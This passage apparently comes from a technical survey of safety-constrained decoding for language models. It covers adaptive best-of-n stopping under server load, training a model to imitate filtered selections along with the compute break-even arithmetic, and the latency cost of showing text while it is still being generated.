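In simulations, the method reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with a lower combined penalty for responses and waiting. Using the measured time reduced this penalty at least as much as a fixed stopping threshold did, and more when waiting times varied a lot and the first batch predicted the second well. Jacobson and colleagues assume that most of the server's load comes from other kinds of request, because many adaptive decoders reacting at once would change the load they react to.

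The method has no cost model. A developer could add one and give infeasible responses no value, so that a second batch would seem most worthwhile when the first contains no feasible response. On a slow server, the decoder might stop anyway and abstain, so users would get more refusals at busy times.

Adaptive sampling also draws more samples for difficult prompts, where the filter's approvals are least reliable. LARA calibrates $\lambda$ for a fixed number of samples, so a developer using a penalised decoder would have to recalibrate $\lambda$ under the adaptive rule.

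### Training a model to imitate the selection

A developer can also run the decoder in advance and train the language model to write the responses the decoder selects. *The Best of N Worlds* lists several methods of this kind, all from 2024. Some train the model to approximate the best-of-$n$ distribution over responses, and others train on comparisons between the best and worst of the $n$ responses. After release, the model generates only one response per prompt, using the same compute as ordinary sampling.

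Retraining breaks even early. Each training example takes about as much compute as serving one response with best-of-16, so the developer recovers the compute after serving roughly as many responses as there were training examples. With 100,000 examples of 500 tokens, selection takes $3.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations and one pass of fine-tuning adds $2 \times 10^{18}$, a total the developer recovers after about 110,000 responses.

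These methods imitate selection by reward alone. Imitating constrained best-of-n would, like any other training, fix $\tau$ in the weights and lose the guarantee on single responses. The model would also learn from any unsafe responses the filter passed by mistake. The developer would need to add refusals as training examples for prompts where the decoder abstained, because the model would otherwise have no examples for them. Keeping the cost check after training restores the limit on the learned cost, and the total compute is then twice that of a plain response instead of 48 times.

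### Showing text as it is written

Chat services usually display an answer as the model writes it, so the first words appear almost at once. Best-of-n can't do this because it has to finish and score every candidate before choosing one. In the earlier example with 16 candidates, the user sees nothing for 4.2 seconds, even though the total time is only slightly longer than usual. With InferenceGuard on Alpaca, the wait was over a minute.

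Methods that commit to text earlier can show it earlier. A token-level decoder can display each token as soon as it chooses it. Blockwise decoding that keeps only one candidate can display each block after selecting it. InferenceGuard, however, keeps 32 beams and can't release a block until all the surviving beams contain it. C-SafeGen's backtracking deletes only the latest passage, so a service could show each passage once it passes the check.

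A service that uses a model trained to imitate the selection can start displaying text at the first token, unless it also runs the cost model on the finished answer.
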